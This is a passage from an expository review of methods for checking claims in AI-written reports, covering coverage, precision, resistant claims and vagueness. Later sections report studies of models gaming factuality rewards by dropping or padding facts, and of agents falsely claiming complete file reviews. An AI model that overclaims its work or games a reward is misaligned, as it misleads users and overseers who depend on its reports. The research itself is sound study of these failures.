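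Accuracy penalizes an unnecessary abstention as much as a false accept. In one case, the model correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted a claim about Labor Day, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule changed the verdict to "not enough information", which still counted as an error but was much better than approving a false claim.

Judges don't always make good use of context, either. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,913 claims from answers to questions about misleading Japanese social media posts. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary details. Adding the original question and full answer lowered the scores of all four open models.

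The two arguments mostly concern different claims. Rules are better when the source entry and formula are known, and a judge is more useful when the wording is hard to interpret.

### Dividing the work

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, describe a system called Sauron that divides the work in this way. It grades AI agents against a list of criteria, such as "the saved Amazon total matches the retrieved account data". For each criterion:

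1. An investigator, which is a language model, searches the agent's files and the log of its actions. It proposes a factual claim and gives the location of the evidence.
2. Software fetches the evidence from that location, and rejects the claim if there is nothing there.
3. If the claim is exact, such as a savings goal of $20,000, fixed code compares it with the stored value. If it needs interpretation, such as the reason a report gives for overspending, it goes to a separate model call.
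4. The investigator proposes a verdict, which Sauron accepts only if verified claims support it.

The model call in the third step receives only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's earlier reasoning can't influence it. The checker can skip this call when the number matches, but only if the claim contains nothing beyond the fact that the code tested.

In the Amazon example, the saved report gave $1,147 and the account data gave $1,832.48, so the agent failed that criterion.

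Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 2,586 criteria from 100 personal-assistant tasks, which people had already graded. They measured how well it found the criteria that the agents had failed, using the score

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of reported failures that were real and R is the share of real failures that the system found. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron had a P of 0.94, an R of 0.97 and an F1 of 0.96. (The formula gives 0.95 from the rounded values of P and R.) The next-best system scored 0.92 and cost $388 to run, compared with $298 for Sauron, or about 12 cents per criterion.

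In a second test, the researchers planted faults in 637 records and paired each one with a clean version. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean versions.

The mechanical comparison contributed almost nothing to these scores. F1 did not change when the researchers sent exact claims to the model instead, but it fell by 0.03 when they removed the model check. GPT-5.6 Sol handled exact claims well, which suggests that the best models have improved since NumPert. Such claims were also fairly rare in this test, and a financial memo would contain many more. The other reasons for using fixed code, such as repeatability, still hold.

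Sauron disagreed with the human graders on 65 criteria, or 2.5%, which is a good result given that two human graders agreed on only 95% before a third person settled their differences. In 62 of the 65 cases, they disagreed about how to read the criterion rather than what the evidence showed. Sauron was usually stricter, and in 34 cases it failed an agent over literal wording or a single clause when people thought the agent had met the criterion overall.

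A drawback of isolating the model is that it sees only the claim and the cited passage, like the checkers in Jeffries' experiment. If the passage reads "Found 20 document(s)", the model can't detect the other 4,752. When a criterion contains "all" or "every", Sauron can run an extra check on whether the evidence covers the whole set. By default it does this only when grading eight or more criteria together, and the check assumes that the verified claims are true.

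## How much of a report can be checked, and which claims resist?

A checker can be right about nearly every claim it accepts and still leave most of a report unexamined. To see this, a reader needs the checker's coverage (the share of claims that get a verdict) and two further measures:

- Precision is the share of accepted claims that are correct.
- Recall is the share of correct claims that the checker accepts.

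Suppose a report contains 200 claims, 60 of them numeric. The checker reaches a verdict on 45 and accepts 40, of which 39 are correct. Recall also depends on the claims it didn't accept, so suppose that someone has checked all 60 numeric claims by hand, with these results:

| Checker's verdict | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 39 | 1 | 40 |
| Rejected | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| No verdict | 12 | 3 | 15 |
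| All numeric claims | 52 | 8 | 60 |

For the numeric claims, precision is 39/40 = 97.5% and recall is 39/52 = 75%. Coverage of the whole report is 45/200 = 22.5%.

Coverage depends heavily on the denominator. Coverage of the numeric claims is 45/60, or 75%. If a study counts only the claims that the checker accepts, coverage of the whole report is 40/200, or 20%. A company selling this checker could truthfully advertise 97.5% precision and 75% coverage, even though the accepted claims make up only a fifth of the report.

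Researchers also use precision and recall to describe how well a checker finds errors. Four of the five claims the checker rejected are wrong, so its precision for errors is 80%. It rejected only four of the eight wrong claims, so its recall for errors is 50%. The checker therefore looks much better at confirming correct claims than at finding wrong ones.

### Unverified claims can be true

In the example, 12 of the 15 numeric claims without a verdict are correct. A reader who took "not verified" to mean "false" would discard those 12 along with the three wrong ones, and would also discard the 140 claims without numbers, which the checker never tested. The 15 claims still deserve a closer look, because a fifth of them are wrong, compared with one in 40 of the accepted claims.

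Readers benefit from knowing why a checker gave no verdict. If it never had last year's accounts, its failure to verify a growth rate is no evidence against that rate. If it had the complete accounts and couldn't find a revenue figure that should be in them, that is some evidence of an error. When the checker labels both claims "not verified", readers can't tell the two cases apart.

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested how well rules and language models find errors in incomplete company accounts. The benchmark has 1,985 sets of accounts based on the filings of 43 large US companies. Forty-three sets are correct, and the other 1,942 are copies in which a program changed one figure. In 119 of the copies, the displayed statements leave out the changed figure. These copies look identical to the correct versions, so no reader could find the error. Panda labelled them "not enough information" and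 excluded them when scoring the language models.

Panda's rule-based checker tests 15 accounting relationships, such as whether assets equal liabilities plus equity. It raised no false alarms on the correct accounts, but found only 1,026 of the 1,942 errors, or 52.8%. It caught all 738 errors that broke a link between two financial statements, for example by giving them different figures for net income, but only 73 of the 516 that broke a link between two years. At the strictest setting, small errors were about as easy to catch as large ones, because detection depended on whether a rule covered the changed figure.

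Expanding the checker to 30 rules let it catch every error, but it also flagged every correct set of accounts. Some of the new rules needed figures that the data didn't contain. For example, cash used for investing includes capital expenditure, acquisitions and other items, but the data listed only capital expenditure. A rule that requires cash used for investing to equal capital expenditure will fail on correct accounts. The checker should abstain when the data lacks some of the items that make up a total.

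Panda gave 14 language models 43 correct sets of accounts and 62 with a visible error. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged at least 95% of the correct accounts as wrong. GPT-4.1 flagged 41 of the 43. In 39 of those cases, its arithmetic was right but it treated missing line items as errors. For Cisco, it added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The simplified statement didn't list the assets that made up the other $16.8 billion.

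The prompt may have encouraged these false alarms. It asked the models to check a list of simplified subtotals, and Panda warns that the results may not hold for other prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 errors without a false alarm, but some of the errors were easy to spot because of their decimals. Raising $532 million by 0.5%, for example, gives $534.66 million, which stands out in accounts that otherwise use whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures, Claude Sonnet 4 found 79% of the errors, still without a false alarm.

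### What a coverage figure leaves out

*DEER* estimates much higher coverage for AI-written research reports, at about 91% of verifiable claims. Its pipeline uses language models to find claims, trace their sources and judge whether the sources support them. The estimate includes factual claims of every kind, so it doesn't show how much of a report could be checked by fixed rules.

The word "verifiable" excludes a lot. The pipeline sorts claims into six types, which fall into five groups:

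| Kind of claim | Counted as verifiable? |
|---|---|
| Has its own citation | Yes |
| Has no citation, but relies on a source cited elsewhere in the report | Yes |
| Summarises the report's own content | No |
| Needs no citation, such as common knowledge | No |
| Needs a source, but none can be identified | No |

It is reasonable to exclude summaries and common knowledge, but the last group contains claims that need evidence, such as an unsourced statement that a new solar panel can survive a Category 4 hurricane. These may be the claims a reader most needs to check, and leaving them out raises the coverage figure. Suppose a report has 100 verifiable claims and another 30 that need a source but have none. If the pipeline can examine 91 of the verifiable claims, it covers 91% of them but only 70% of all the claims that need evidence.

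Of the verifiable claims, 37.5% have no citation of their own, so the pipeline traces them back to earlier citations. If one sentence cites a source for a solar cell's efficiency and the next explains the reason for that efficiency without a citation, the pipeline checks the second sentence against the same source. To reach 91%, it must find the right source for about three-quarters of these uncited claims.

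Some claims never enter the calculation because the pipeline doesn't extract them. In two reports where people had marked 728 claims, the pipeline found about 91% of them with the settings the researchers chose for large-scale use. If it misses verifiable claims at the same rate, it can examine about 83% of the claims (0.91 × 0.91).

The pipeline can also reach the wrong verdict on a claim it covers. With the chosen settings, it matched the human verdict on 77% of a sample of 100 claims. It did better, at 88.5%, on a set that included claims the researchers had deliberately made false.

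The same caution applies to any score that leaves out claims, such as NumTrace's, whose scorer skipped over a third of Claude's numerical claims.

### Eight kinds of resistant claim

Claims can resist checking for quite different reasons. More data would settle some of them, while others need a definition or a person's judgement.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing source data | "The German subsidiary grew by 9%", when the accounts give only group totals | Better data |
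| Figure only in a chart | "Sales peaked at 310 units in May", when the source is a line graph without labels | Better data: the values behind the chart |
| Disputed definition | "The division makes up 19% of the business" | A declared definition |
| Summary of many texts | "Customers often complain about delivery" | A declared threshold, and reliable labels for the texts |
| Cause | "Revenue rose because of the new prices" | Better data, plus judgement about what else could explain the rise |
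| Forecast | "Revenue will reach $5 billion next year" | Judgement now, data later |
| Judgement | "The error in the accounts is immaterial" | Human judgement |
| Misleading selection | "Revenue rose 12%", without mentioning that it is still below its level two years ago | Human judgement, with some help from reporting rules |

A sentence can belong to several rows. "The new prices will make the division more profitable" contains a forecast and a causal claim, and its truth depends on how the company defines profit.

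### Missing data and charts

Developers often compress a language model by storing its internal numbers less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. They then publish test scores and state that the compressed model performs as well as the original, a claim that ought to be easy to check. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 eligible claims of this kind from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documents.

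Five of the 16 claims could not be assessed numerically. Four lacked a number the calculation needs, such as the number of test questions or the original model's score. For two of them, the main evidence was an image of a chart with no numbers to extract. The fifth claim was about image captions, which get a graded score, and Singh's method works only for answers that are either right or wrong. A different method could assess that claim without more data.

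Singh does not call any of the 16 claims false and thinks several are very probably correct. The sample is too small to show how common the problem is in other publications.

None of the 16 sources released the models' individual answers for the tasks the claims were about, although Singh estimates that such a file would be only a few megabytes. With those answers, anyone could recalculate the scores and see which questions the two models answered differently.

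Reading values from a chart only partly substitutes for having them in a table. If 100 percentage points span 500 pixels, each pixel represents 0.2 points. A checker could confirm that one bar is about 10 points higher than another, but not that two models differ by 0.1 points. It would need a wider tolerance for values read from a chart.

### Definitions and thresholds

Missing data and imprecise claims both hindered Singh's audit. Ten of the 16 claims used only words such as "negligible", and none stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent. Without such a margin, a claim can't be tested against its author's own standard.

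Once someone declares a margin, it is possible to calculate how large a test has to be. Let m be the margin and p the share of questions that only one of the two models gets right. Singh's formula for the number of questions is

n ≈ 6.183 × p / m²

This gives an 80% chance of confirming that the models are equivalent within the margin, assuming that they really are equally accurate. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, p is typically 0.14 for a compressed model and its original. A margin of two percentage points then requires

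6.183 × 0.14 / 0.02² ≈ 2,164 questions

A margin of one point requires four times as many, about 8,656. The word "negligible" could describe either margin.

Even the 11 claims that could be assessed required inputs that their sources did not supply. Singh applied a margin of two points to all of them and found that ten had used enough test questions. The result for the other depended on p, which none of the sources had reported, so Singh estimated it from other models.

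Disputed definitions have a similar solution. In the earlier Caterpillar example, a segment made up 19.1% or 17.5% of the business, depending on which total an agent divided by. If a report states which total it uses, a checker can recalculate the percentage. Readers may still prefer the other definition, but they can see where they disagree.

Checking a claim that summarizes many texts requires a definition of its vague terms as well as a way to read the texts. *Evergreen* includes the claim that a restaurant's "common criticisms" include its cash-only policy, and it defines "common" as at least 10% of reviews. The restaurant has 1,609 reviews, so the system's language model must find the criticism in at least 161 of them for the claim to hold. If "common" meant 5%, 81 would be enough, so with 100 such reviews the claim would be true under the 5% definition and false under the 10% one.

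Some claims are worded so that checking them takes much less reading. To confirm that "some reviewers enjoy the chicken salad", the system needs to find only one reviewer who does. One review that mentions vegan options refutes the claim that none do, but confirming that claim could mean reading every review. The system saves money by stopping as soon as the answer is certain, or by reading a random sample until the answer is clear enough.

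The researchers tested the system on 32 claims about restaurant reviews and customer-service conversations, half of them supported by the data. When Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the data, the system's F1 for finding unsupported claims was 0.94, at an average cost of $5.05 per claim. With a smaller Qwen model, F1 was 0.87 and the cost was $0.18. The best competing method, in which a model wrote and ran its own Python code, had an F1 of 0.83 and cost $1.29. Checking 200 such claims with Opus would cost about $1,000, so a company might check only some of them.

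Exact counts and close rankings were hard even for the strongest model. One claim, based on 2,687 conversations with Uber's support staff, was that 776 customers had complained about poor driver behavior. If a model mislabels 2% of the conversations, about 54 labels are wrong, and the total will be exactly 776 only if the errors cancel out. The same errors would rarely change the verdict on a claim that "most customers" were satisfied, unless the share was close to half.

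The scores have two important limits. All the systems received the thresholds for vague words, so the test doesn't show whether a checker would choose sensible ones. The researchers also used a majority vote of three language models to decide the correct answers, because reading every text by hand was impractical. One researcher labelled a sample of 104 texts without seeing the models' labels and agreed with them on 98.1%, which is reassuring, but the models' labels could still be wrong in close cases.

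### Causes and forecasts

A checker can often test part of a causal claim. Suppose revenue rose from $4,012 million to $4,478 million, and a company acquired during the year contributed $300 million. Excluding the acquisition, revenue rose by $166 million, or 4.1%. If a memo attributes the whole 12% rise to new prices, a checker can disprove it from the accounts alone.

But they can't show that the new prices caused the remaining 4.1%. Demand might have risen anyway, or a competitor might have closed. Estimating the effect of the prices would require knowing what revenue would have been without them. A trial that introduced the new prices in randomly chosen shops would provide much better evidence, and a checker could recalculate its results. A person would still have to judge whether the trial shops resembled the rest of the business and whether anything else changed at the same time.

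Forecasts also contain parts that a checker can test. If a memo predicts revenue of $5.0 billion next year because growth will stay at 12%, the calculation is

4,478 × 1.12 ≈ 5,015

so the forecast follows from its assumption. Whether growth will stay at 12% is a matter of judgement until next year's accounts come out. Those accounts will settle whether revenue reached $5.0 billion, but not whether the forecast was reasonable when the company made it. And if the memo gave a 70% chance of reaching that figure, a single outcome would say little about whether 70% was right. That would take a record of many forecasts.

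### Judgements

A threshold can make a vague word testable, but it sometimes changes what the claim means. In accounting, an error is material if it could matter to someone relying on the accounts. Panda notes that people often use 5% as a first rule of thumb, but that SEC staff guidance warns against relying on any numerical threshold alone. A program can calculate that an error is 3% of profit, but a reader would probably consider that error important if it turned a loss into a profit. A program that called every error below 5% "immaterial" would give repeatable results, but it would be checking the size of the error rather than whether it could matter to a reader.

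An audit of medical notes gives some evidence on how claims that need judgement fare under review. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied three commercial AI products that listen to or read a medical consultation and write the clinical note. The products wrote 565 notes from 142 recorded or invented consultations. A language model searched the notes for possible errors and kept the 5,898 it ranked as most important. Two models then tried to refute each one, and a third decided when they disagreed. This review upheld 618 of the possible errors.

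The share upheld depended strongly on the kind of error:

| Alleged error | Number reviewed | Upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measured value | 115 | 32.2% |
| Invented content | 395 | 24.6% |
| Missing fact | 1,284 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility recorded as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

These are shares of alleged errors. In the first row, the reviewers upheld 32% of the first model's reports of a wrong dose or value, which doesn't mean that 32% of the doses in the notes were wrong.

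A dose in a note is relatively easy to compare with what the doctor said. In one consultation, the doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave 500 mg up to four times a day, half the intended dose. A missing fact is harder to assess, because the reviewer has to read the whole note and decide whether it should have included the fact. When Fox and colleagues had a model examine 40 rejected reports of missing facts, the model found the fact elsewhere in the note in ten cases.

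However, Fox and colleagues warn that the differences partly reflect their strict review standard. They told the reviewing models to reject an alleged error if there was any defensible reason to, and judgements are easier to dispute than numbers. To measure the effect, they had one of the models review 1,295 of the alleged errors again, with instructions to uphold anything a reasonable reviewer would want to correct. The share it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

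The gap between kinds of error also shrank. The highest rate in this sample was 11 times the lowest under the strict standard and 1.5 times the lowest under the lenient one, although the order stayed broadly similar. The rate for text under the wrong heading changed the most, from 4.3% to 88.5%. The model nearly always produced a reason not to count such text as an error, but it also labeled most of it as needing correction. The first model's selection of important errors may also have affected these differences.

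Fox and colleagues also asked two clinicians to review 13 alleged errors that the models had rated important but rejected. The clinicians considered all 13 genuine, but they also accepted nearly everything else they saw, so this is weak evidence about how many rejected errors were real. It still shows again that failing to verify a claim, in this case an alleged error, doesn't prove it false.

### True numbers that mislead

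A report can mislead even if every number in it is correct and has the right binding. Suppose revenue was $5,015 million two years ago, $4,012 million last year and $4,478 million this year. "Revenue rose 12%" is true, but revenue is still 11% below its level two years ago. A checker that tests only the claims in the text will accept the 12% without checking the earlier figure.

Singh found an extreme example among the compressed models. On one test of 198 questions, a compressed model got 34 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly, and 34 right that the original had got wrong. Its accuracy was unchanged, so the developer could truthfully write "no change in accuracy". But the result had changed for a third of the questions, which could matter a great deal to someone who relies on the model for a particular task. Such large changes were unusual, and the median share of questions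 with a changed result was 7.2% among 145 comparisons with identical accuracy.

Reporting rules can help with known problems like this one. Singh proposes that developers publish the share of changed results next to the difference in accuracy, and a program could easily check that both are there. A company could likewise require five years of figures with every growth rate. But a rule can only require information that someone has already recognised as important. If the 12% rise came from a single large order that won't be repeated, five years of revenue figures won't reveal it, so someone who knows the business has to notice the omission from the memo.

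## Can a report pass by saying less, or by saying it vaguely?

A report can score well by stating few numbers. Suppose a report should contain 20 figures. Report A states all 20 and gets 18 right. Report B states only four, all correct, and uses phrases like "rose strongly" instead of the other 16.

| Score | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: correct figures as a share of stated figures | 18/20 = 90% | 4/4 = 100% |
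| Correct figures as a share of required figures | 18/20 = 90% | 4/20 = 20% |

Precision ranks B above A, although most readers would prefer A. Coverage doesn't reveal the problem either if it counts only the numbers in the text, because a checker with complete data can check every number in both reports.

B can be the better report, because A contains two wrong figures. If each wrong figure does as much harm as c correct figures do good, A scores 18 − 2c and B scores 4, so A is better only if c is below 7. For drug doses, c could easily be higher. Someone has to judge how harmful a wrong figure is, and ranking reports by precision skips that judgement.

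Vague wording can have quite different causes, and the evidence for each is different:

- The writer may be honestly uncertain. Experiments show that making doubtful claims less specific does make them more accurate.
- Training may have rewarded the model for saying less. Researchers have seen models state fewer facts after training that rewarded accuracy. It is only an inference that a model would learn to replace figures with "rose strongly" to satisfy a checker of numbers, because none of the studies below trained a model against one.
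- The wording may imply more work than the writer did. Researchers have observed this directly in reports by AI agents, but have only inferred that training causes it.

### Rewards that favor saying less

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. If the score is precision, the model can most easily get a perfect score by saying very little, because an answer with one correct fact gets 100%, while an answer with 49 correct facts and one error gets 98%.

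*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026; first released in August 2025) reports that rewarding precision alone led a model to write much shorter and less detailed answers. Rewarding detail as well created another loophole. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", an early version of the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and accurate, but hardly any of it was about him.

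They therefore designed a reward with three parts:

F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that the evidence supports. W is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 if it doesn't. λ and μ are the weights on detail and the judge's preference. The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on six sets of questions.

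| Reward | Precision | Supported facts per answer | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, larger weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

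With the precision reward alone, the number of supported facts rose from 23.5 to 30.0, which doesn't fit the idea that rewarding precision makes answers shorter. The model instead gamed the reward with less relevant facts, which lowered the win rate. The "+ 1" in the formula may be part of the reason, because it gives very short answers low scores. An answer with one correct fact scores only 1/2, while an answer with 50 correct facts scores 50/51.

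The loss of detail does appear earlier in training. Chen and colleagues first had the model imitate the most precise of ten answers to each question. Precision rose to 55.9%, but the number of supported facts fell to 17.5.

The main model puts weight on precision and preference but none on detail. The judge's preference kept the answers relevant. No people checked the results, so they depend entirely on automatic scoring.

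Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, found a much clearer loss of detail. Their reward gave an answer 1 point if every claim in it was correct and 0 otherwise, then subtracted up to 0.2 if the answer contained little information. Suppose each claim independently has a 90% chance of being correct. The chance that a whole answer is correct is

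- 0.9²³ ≈ 9% with 23 claims
- 0.9¹¹ ≈ 31% with 11 claims

Even after losing the full 0.2, the shorter answer earns more on average, 0.11 points against 0.09.

After this training, Qwen3-4B went from 22.6 claims per answer to 11.2 on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers. The share of answers without errors rose from 38% to 75%, and the share of claims that were correct rose from 90% to 96%, but the number of correct claims per answer fell from about 20 to 11. Another model, MiMo-7B, went from 14.2 claims to 6.2 when answering questions about a supplied document, which is closer to writing a memo from a set of accounts. Wang and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the loss of detail, and each had drawbacks. Their scoring also counts an answer with no claims, such as a refusal, as correct.

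Larger models don't seem to have a general tendency toward vagueness. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) compares the probabilities that models assign to a correct general statement and an incorrect specific one. Smaller models assigned a higher probability to the general statement, but larger models assigned a higher probability to the specific one.

Models can inflate factuality scores without adding useful facts. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *CORE* that repeating obvious statements, such as that Joe Biden is a human, could raise a precision score. Their method, Core, gives credit only for claims that are informative and don't repeat each other. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) found in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* that adding sentences with no content raised scores on most of the automatic measures they tested, although a prompted language-model judge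 was fairly resistant.

A checker of numbers needs a similar safeguard and should count each fact only once. Otherwise, if a memo has one correct figure and one wrong one, repeating the correct figure nine more times raises its precision from 50% to 10/11, or 91%.

### Claims about work the agent didn't do

AI agents often describe their own work in their reports, for example by stating how many files they reviewed. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested whether these descriptions were true.

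The study tested 12 models on five tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting 240 mathematical proofs. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three tasks, which left 1,140 runs. Each of the eight proprietary models could fit all the files for any one task in its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

Software searched the log of each run for text from the files. It counted a file as opened if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared in no other file. If any files were unopened, a language-model judge compared a list of them with the agent's report.

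Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In those incomplete runs:

- 52.8% of the reports falsely claimed a complete review.
- 27.5% didn't mention the gap.
- 19.6% admitted that the review was incomplete.

In 80.4% of incomplete runs, the report was misleading because it made a false claim or left out the gap. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The judge's classifications were fairly stable, with all eight repeated verdicts agreeing for 91% of incomplete runs.

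Some false claims were blatant. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs and reported reading all of them in full. Others depended on ambiguous words. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had "cross-checked" the 240 proofs against meeting minutes and review rules, but it had never opened 219 of them. Smyth and colleagues class this as an omission because the report never directly states that the model read the proofs.

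In a report on a payments service, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but an agent can compile a file without seeing its contents, and this one had not opened 85 of the modules. Checking the numbers alone would not have revealed the omission.

These claims matter because the files contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 42.0% for agents that didn't mention that their review was incomplete and 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete at least warned the reader, but they missed even more defects, 76.8%, partly because many of them were reviewing proofs, where the defects were hard to spot.

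Having agents delegate reading to other agents improved the reviews but did not make the reports more honest. In a separate experiment with six models, requiring delegation reduced incomplete runs from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete runs with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, but they didn't test this explanation. They designed the tasks to require thorough reading because simpler tasks didn't reliably produce the behavior. The rates therefore don't apply to agents' work in general.

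A checker with access to the log could catch many of these claims. It could compare "read all 240 proofs" with the number of proofs the agent opened, much as the researchers' software did. "Cross-checked" is harder to check, because someone has to decide whether the word implies that the agent read the files.

### When a vaguer claim is better

Vagueness can be useful when a writer is uncertain. If a model can't determine whether revenue grew by 11% or 12%, "between 10% and 13%" is more helpful than a refusal and doesn't present a guess as fact.

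In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) defend this kind of imprecision by treating a claim as a commitment to a set of possibilities. The vaguer the claim, the larger the set, and a refusal rules nothing out. They prefer making a claim vaguer to adding a word such as "likely", because it is unclear what probability "likely" stands for.

Their method has four steps:

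1. A model answers the same question 100 times, and software groups the answers that mean the same thing.
2. Starting from the most common answer, a language model adds the most similar ones to form larger and larger sets. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020, it would add 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often.
3. A language model writes a claim that describes each set.
4. Software uses questions with known answers to decide how large the set must be to reach a chosen level of accuracy.

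The last step provides a statistical guarantee:

P(error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

where ε is the highest acceptable error rate and α is the accepted risk of exceeding it. The guarantee holds only if new questions resemble those used in the last step.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of short factual questions. Accuracy rose as the claims became vaguer, and it stayed within the guaranteed range. But because they had changed the marking instructions to avoid penalizing vague answers, the scores don't show whether the answers were still useful.

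They trained a model to rewrite claims at different levels of confidence. In one example, the original claim was that Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994. At a moderate level, the model wrote that he was born in 1994. At a higher level, it wrote that he was born on "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which is too vague to be useful.

*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures both the gain in accuracy and the loss of detail. GPT-5.4 answered 2,280 prompts, and software split the answers into 11,705 claims. For each claim, the paper's system keeps the original wording if the evidence seems strong enough, tries a vaguer version if it doesn't, and deletes the claim if even the vaguer version seems unsupported.

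| Treatment of doubtful material | Supported claims | Detail retained |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 92.3% | 100% |
| Delete the whole answer | 98.3% | 62.9% |
| Delete the claim | 98.8% | 92.5% |
| Make the claim vaguer, or delete it if necessary | 98.7% | 93.8% |

Editing individual claims preserved far more detail than deleting whole answers. Making claims vaguer had an advantage of only 1.3 percentage points over deleting them, and that figure depends on Huang and colleagues' choice to count a vague claim as 0.6 of a precise one.

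Their overall score gives 1 point for a correct precise claim, 0.6 for a correct vague one, nothing for an omission and −1 for an error, then divides by the number of claims. Applied to the two reports at the start of this section, it gives

- Report A: (18 − 2) / 20 = 0.80
- Report B: (4 + 16 × 0.6) / 20 = 0.68

A therefore scores higher, but B would if a vague claim were worth more than 0.75. If "rose strongly" were worth nothing, B's score would be 0.20. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which a stricter threshold for keeping specific wording makes the text more reliable but less detailed.

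### Are hedges a useful warning?

Models' unprompted hedges only weakly indicate their errors. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and one missing a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

Most wrong answers (75.3%) contained no clear hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often than the others, 64.0% of the time compared with 40.2%. But in a randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one correct answer, the wrong one would sound less certain only 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance.

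Half of the questions were deliberately incomplete, and the models answered with little or no written reasoning. Sadi and colleagues also tested no proprietary models, so the figures may not apply to the best current systems.

A model may remove even a well-placed hedge when it edits text. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase or rewrite 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether the original or the new version sounded more certain. On a sample of 240 pairs, its judgements were closer to the average human judgement than a typical individual's were.

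The level of certainty changed in 12.5 to 75.3% of the rewritten sentences, depending on the model and task. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one case, a radiology report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and Qwen3-8B presented it as the cause.

Repeated paraphrasing made this worse in the medical text. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Instructions to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the same level of certainty together reduced the share of scientific paraphrases with altered certainty only from 50.6% to 40.1%. With these instructions, increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common.

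Proof-Carrying Numbers can allow a wider tolerance for a figure with "about" in front of it, so adding or removing the word could change the verdict. A checker should therefore run on the final text. It also needs to handle hedges well, since hedged wording causes some false alarms in the financial checker FinGround.

### Making omissions count

The most direct way to expose Report B is to list the 20 required figures in advance. A program can then look for each one and give no credit for "rose strongly". But someone has to write the list and keep it up to date, and like other reporting rules, it can miss things nobody expected.

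A list can also encourage padding. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied models trained with a reward for covering the items on a list. The answers became more complete, but they also became longer and contained more unnecessary or incorrect content. On one set of medical questions, the new answers beat the original model's only 10.6% of the time. Adding a reward for making each part of the answer necessary and correct raised the win rate to 68.0%, with similar coverage of the list.

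*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward that combines a list of facts with a penalty for long answers. Researchers have tried lists of required facts in training, but these two studies cover general and medical answers, not financial reports.

If nobody has listed the facts a report should contain, software can compare the report with its sources and count what is missing. Older methods divide the number of correct facts in an answer by a preset expected number. Chen and colleagues point out that this can give a score above 100%. For example, an answer with 25 correct facts would score 125% if the expected number were 20. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) instead proposes three automatic measures that compare an answer with a collection of reference texts.

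A company's accounts may contain hundreds of numbers, though, and a good memo leaves most of them out. *Beyond Precision* (2026) addresses this by giving important facts more weight. Omitting a large loss, for example, should count against a memo much more than omitting a minor fee. Someone still has to decide which facts are important, or trust a model to do so.

A company could also give vague words a numeric meaning, such as defining "about" as within 5% and "rose strongly" as growth of at least 10%. A checker could then accept "rose strongly" for growth of 11.6%, but also for growth of 40%. A model trained against this rule might learn to choose the vaguest phrase that passes, so a vague phrase should earn less credit than the exact figure. Readers may also understand the words differently.

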